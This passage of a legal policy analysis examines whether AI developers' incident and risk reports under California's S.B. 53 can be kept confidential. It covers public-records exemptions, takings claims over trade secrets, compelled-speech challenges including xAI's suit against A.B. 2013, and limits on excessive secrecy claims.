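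*Argus Leader* makes it easier to keep AI incidents secret, because an agency can now withhold a report even if it contains nothing that a rival could exploit. A developer that never publishes its near misses could argue that every report of one is confidential. Someone who wanted the report could reply that the fact of an escape is not commercial information, or that the agency has not met a 2016 amendment's requirement that it foresee harm from releasing the report. Courts have disagreed about how much harm the amendment requires.

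Voluntary safety reports already had strong protection. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), an advocacy group asked for safety analyses that an association of nuclear plant operators had given the regulator on condition that they stay private. The federal appeals court in Washington let the regulator withhold them because the operators did not customarily release such material. Developers that share incident information with NIST, the NSA and CISA under the 2026 federal practices could rely on the same reasoning.

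### When a report is passed on or stolen

A California report can lose protection when officials share it with another government body. S.B. 53 does not require them to notify the developer or obtain a promise of secrecy. Under the state's general records law, releasing an exempt document to the public waives the exemption, but sending it to another agency that agrees to treat it as confidential does not. Cal OES should therefore get that agreement before sending a report. California's exemption does not bind federal agencies, so a report with no commercial content could be available to someone who requests it from a federal agency while remaining exempt under California law.

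Theft is a more serious danger, because an agency with reports from every developer holds a list of flaws that some developers may not have fixed. In January 2024, intruders broke into an online system where chemical plants filed security assessments with CISA. The agency found no evidence that the intruders had copied anything, but it warned companies that they might have reached vulnerability assessments and site security plans.

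Theft from an agency does not in itself end a trade secret's protection, but posting the stolen information online usually does. The developer would probably get no compensation from the agency, because courts generally apply the ban on uncompensated takings only to deliberate government acts. The simplest precaution is for agencies to collect less information. California's four-item incident report would be of little use to a thief, but the EU's root cause analyses and Model Reports could be very useful.

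### Whether disclosure takes the developer's property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property for this purpose if state law recognises them as such. Monsanto had given the EPA confidential data to register its pesticides, and it objected when the agency disclosed the data and used them to assess competitors' applications. The law had changed twice, and the Court reached a different answer for each period:

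- Before 1972 the pesticide statute did not address disclosure. Monsanto had no promise of secrecy, so there was no taking.
- Between 1972 and 1978 the law barred the EPA from disclosing data that a company had marked as a trade secret. Disclosing those data could be a taking.
- From 1978 the law allowed disclosure of health, safety and environmental data. Monsanto submitted its data knowing this and received permission to sell its products in return, so there was no taking.

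Monsanto could not stop the disclosures even where they amounted to a taking. Its remedy was to claim compensation.

Tobacco companies had more success in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). A Massachusetts law required them to list the ingredients of each brand by weight, and let the state publish the lists if that could reduce public health risks. The federal appeals court for New England struck down the requirement as an uncompensated taking. Publication would have given away recipes that the companies had spent heavily to protect. The lead opinion distinguished *Monsanto* because Massachusetts offered nothing in return except the right to keep selling a lawful product.

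In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit disagreed with that last point. Oregon required drug makers to report on large price increases and let the state publish their trade secrets if the public interest required it. The judges held that selling in a highly regulated market is a valuable benefit, and that a company that prefers secrecy can stop selling in Oregon. They acknowledged a 2015 Supreme Court decision that rejected similar reasoning when the government took part of farmers' raisin crops, but thought *Monsanto* was the closer precedent. The ruling was narrow, because the industry had challenged every possible publication at once, and the judges held only that some would be lawful.

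In its petition to the Supreme Court, PhRMA (2026), the drug makers' trade association, argued that on this reasoning its members could never bring a takings claim. On 22 June 2026, the Court asked the federal government for its views on the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). If the Court takes the case, its decision could settle whether a state can require companies to give up trade secrets to sell there.

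The property argument is weak against a duty to report to a regulator. The developer can still keep the secret from rivals, so it has lost little of value. The argument would be stronger if California later opened its files to the public. Developers that had reported under a promise of confidentiality could then compare their position to Monsanto's between 1972 and 1978. The promise to them is less firm than the one Monsanto received, because California's exemption generally permits officials to withhold a record but does not forbid them to release it. The legislature could avoid the argument by opening only reports filed after the change.

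A duty to share with rivals is more vulnerable, because it gives the secret to the companies the owner most wants to keep it from. In *Monsanto*, the Court accepted that letting the EPA use one company's data to assess another's application served a public purpose, since it avoided duplicate research and brought products to market faster. Warning rivals about a dangerous flaw would surely serve a public purpose too. But Monsanto received a registration in return for its data, while California's law gives developers no new permission. If the Supreme Court preferred the reasoning in *Reilly*, a forced transfer of valuable safeguards could require compensation. A federal approval system like the one in the MONITOR Act would be much closer to *Monsanto*, because a developer would submit its information in exchange for permission to release a model.

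Developers also have an argument that pesticide makers lacked. For the period before 1972, the Court reasoned partly that the pesticide industry had long been regulated, so Monsanto should have known that disclosure was possible. Frontier AI had almost no specific regulation before 2025, so a developer could reasonably have expected that techniques it invented before then would stay secret. That expectation is weaker for newer work. A sharing law could avoid most of the dispute by covering only incidents and the remedy for each flaw, or by making recipients pay, as the pesticide scheme does.

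### When a disclosure duty is compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. How closely a court examines a disclosure law depends on the kind of speech the law requires. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still have to pay court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and not too burdensome.

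Other rules on commercial speech usually get intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. If a law makes a company express a view on a contested subject, courts apply strict scrutiny, which most laws fail. The Ninth Circuit has decided four important cases on reporting laws since 2024.

| Case | What the law required | Who received it | Result |
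|---|---|---|---|
| *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) | Whether and how social media companies define hate speech, extremism and disinformation | California, for publication | Probably unconstitutional |
| *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) | Opinions on how online services might harm children | California, in confidence | Probably unconstitutional |
| *Stolfi* (2025) | Drug prices, costs and reasons for increases | Oregon, for publication | Upheld |
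| *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (2026) | A company's own emissions | The public | Allowed to proceed |
| *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (2026) | Emissions of suppliers and customers; predictions of climate risk | The public | Probably unconstitutional |

In *X Corp.*, the court objected that California was making companies take positions on controversial categories of content in language the state had chosen. The Oregon law instead required drug makers to disclose economic facts about particular products. The drug makers objected to having to explain their price increases, but the judges replied that a company can report which factors it considered, as historical fact, without giving an opinion.

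The climate decision, issued on 9 November, is the most worrying for AI laws. According to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), the court objected that companies had to make predictive, subjective and potentially ideological judgments about climate risk and their future operations. A summary of catastrophic risk from an AI model also requires predictions, and people disagree strongly about such risks.

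California could answer that S.B. 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and requires it to summarise only assessments it has already made. Under the reasoning in *Stolfi*, the company's conclusions are therefore historical facts. An incident report is easier to defend than a risk summary because it mainly contains a date and a description of an event. If a court struck down the risk summaries, S.B. 53's severability clause should preserve the duty to report incidents.

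The court treated Oregon's reports as commercial speech because they concerned drugs on sale. Models that a company uses only internally are not for sale, so a developer could argue that reports on them are not commercial speech and that strict scrutiny applies. Even then, the state would have a good chance of winning, since preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest and a confidential report is a limited way to pursue it.

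### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

xAI's lawsuit is the first major test of these arguments against an AI disclosure law. California's A.B. 2013 has required developers of generative AI since 1 January 2026 to publish a high-level summary of their training data covering twelve topics. It concerns transparency about data and not catastrophic risk, and the summaries go directly on the companies' websites.

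xAI sued on 29 December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). It argued that the law takes its property, compels speech and is too vague. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement while the case continues, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

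The property claim failed at this stage mainly because it was abstract. The judge accepted that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret, but xAI had not shown that a high-level summary would reveal one. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The ruling did not decide whether the law is valid. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes the judge as seeing "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but an injunction requires a likelihood. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) makes the same point.

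xAI appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supported the state on the speech claim. It argued that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products (Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*). At the hearing on 18 November, the three appeal judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited the drug-price and climate decisions, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

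If xAI wins its challenge to A.B. 2013, incident reports would not necessarily be at risk, because that law requires publication and does not offer confidential reporting. If xAI loses, the ruling would help California defend S.B. 53's transparency reports, but would not settle whether a risk assessment counts as factual.

### Whether confidential reports raise the same problem

The First Amendment can apply to mandatory reports even if the state keeps them confidential. In *NetChoice*, California argued that the Amendment did not cover such reports. The Ninth Circuit disagreed and applied strict scrutiny because the law required companies to judge what content might harm children.

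Still, a confidential report usually imposes less on the speaker. In 1995 another federal appeals court upheld a tax form on which businesses report large cash payments, reasoning that the form supplied information to the government and did not make anyone spread a message. In 2011 a court in Washington took the same view of confidential reports by investment managers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The majority in *Stolfi* found these cases persuasive and would have applied strict scrutiny only to reports that demand political or ideological statements. It did not have to decide the question because Oregon's law survived either way, so a later panel could adopt the stricter approach.

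The *Stolfi* majority also distinguished reports to the government from laws that make one private party inform another. A duty to warn rivals directly belongs to the second group, where the legal basis for strict scrutiny is more settled. Such a warning neither advertises a product nor informs a customer, so a court might not treat it as commercial speech. If developers report to an agency and the agency writes the warning, the warning is the government's speech. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court suggested a similar arrangement, in which North Carolina would publish fundraisers' financial reports itself instead of making fundraisers recite the figures to donors.

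These precedents do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which belong to other circuits. Courts could therefore uphold a reporting duty in one state and strike down an identical one in another until the Supreme Court intervened.

### Keeping secrets during a lawsuit

A developer that refuses to report may argue that a lawsuit would expose the secret it is protecting. Courts routinely handle such claims in disputes between competitors, and can issue a protective order that limits documents to named lawyers and experts and forbids any use outside the case. In *Brown Bag Software v. Symantec* (1992), the Ninth Circuit approved an order that kept a software company's in-house lawyer from seeing a competitor's secrets, because he also advised his employer on competitive matters. If a rival sued to get a warning it was entitled to under a sharing law, the judge could likewise restrict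 the evidence to outside lawyers and independent experts.

California lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to reveal it in litigation unless the refusal would conceal fraud or cause injustice. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), a state appeal court held that the owner must first prove the information is a trade secret, and the other side must then show it needs the information to prove its case. The Attorney General should be able to show such a need for the logs of a model's escape, because they may be the only reliable record of what the model did.

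Judges can seal court filings, but in California they must find an interest that outweighs public access and seal no more than necessary. Parties usually file a redacted version for the public and a complete version for the judge. Monitoring rules and model architecture could stay sealed, but the fact that an incident occurred probably could not.

A judge can also write a disclosure order narrowly, for example by requiring the developer to tell Cal OES what the model did and which safeguard failed, but not how it trained the model. If the order itself has to identify a secret, the court can put the details in a sealed appendix, as the Ninth Circuit allowed in *Henry Hope X-Ray Products v. Marron Carrel* (1982).

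### Whether excessive secrecy claims can defeat the duty

A developer cannot withhold a report from Cal OES by falsely claiming secrecy, but it might be able to do so by citing a federal contract. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and the federal government. If a Pentagon contract forbade a developer to reveal anything about a model's performance, the developer could argue that it must not report an incident involving that model. The federal government would know about the contract, but California might not learn of the incident or the conflict.

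Excessive claims do much more damage to the public version. In Oregon, drug makers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports by May 2020, and more than 10,500 claims by December 2023. The state can override a claim in the public interest, but it had not published any claimed secrets when the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2025. The state's lawyer accepted that the lawsuit might have influenced this. An agency that expects to be sued over every release has a strong reason not to override claims, whether or not they are genuine.

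American chemicals regulators have also struggled to check companies' secrecy claims. In 2005 the GAO found that about 95% of companies' notices of new chemicals contained information they claimed as confidential, while the EPA had the resources to challenge only about 14 claims a year. Under changes Congress made in 2016, companies have to justify most claims when they make them, the EPA must review at least a quarter of most kinds of claims, and most claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again. A separate federal law on chemical hazards lets the EPA fine companies for frivolous secrecy claims.

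S.B. 53 requires a justification but has none of the other safeguards. CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, noted that AI companies commonly cite trade secrets to avoid sharing information about their models. A developer could black out the risk thresholds in its published safety framework and add a single line citing trade secrets and cybersecurity, and the state might never respond. It could also ask Cal OES to leave details of its incidents out of the annual summary. Cal OES decides, but an office without AI specialists may find it easier to agree.

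Lawmakers could make excessive trade-secret claims harder without exposing real secrets. They could require developers to give Cal OES the unredacted version of every document they publish, and have the agency review a sample. They could also make redactions about an unreleased model expire soon after its release, and specify that the date of an incident, the harm and the type of safeguard that failed are never trade secrets. xAI's early defeat suggests that courts would uphold such limits, at least against a developer that cannot identify the secret it stands to lose.
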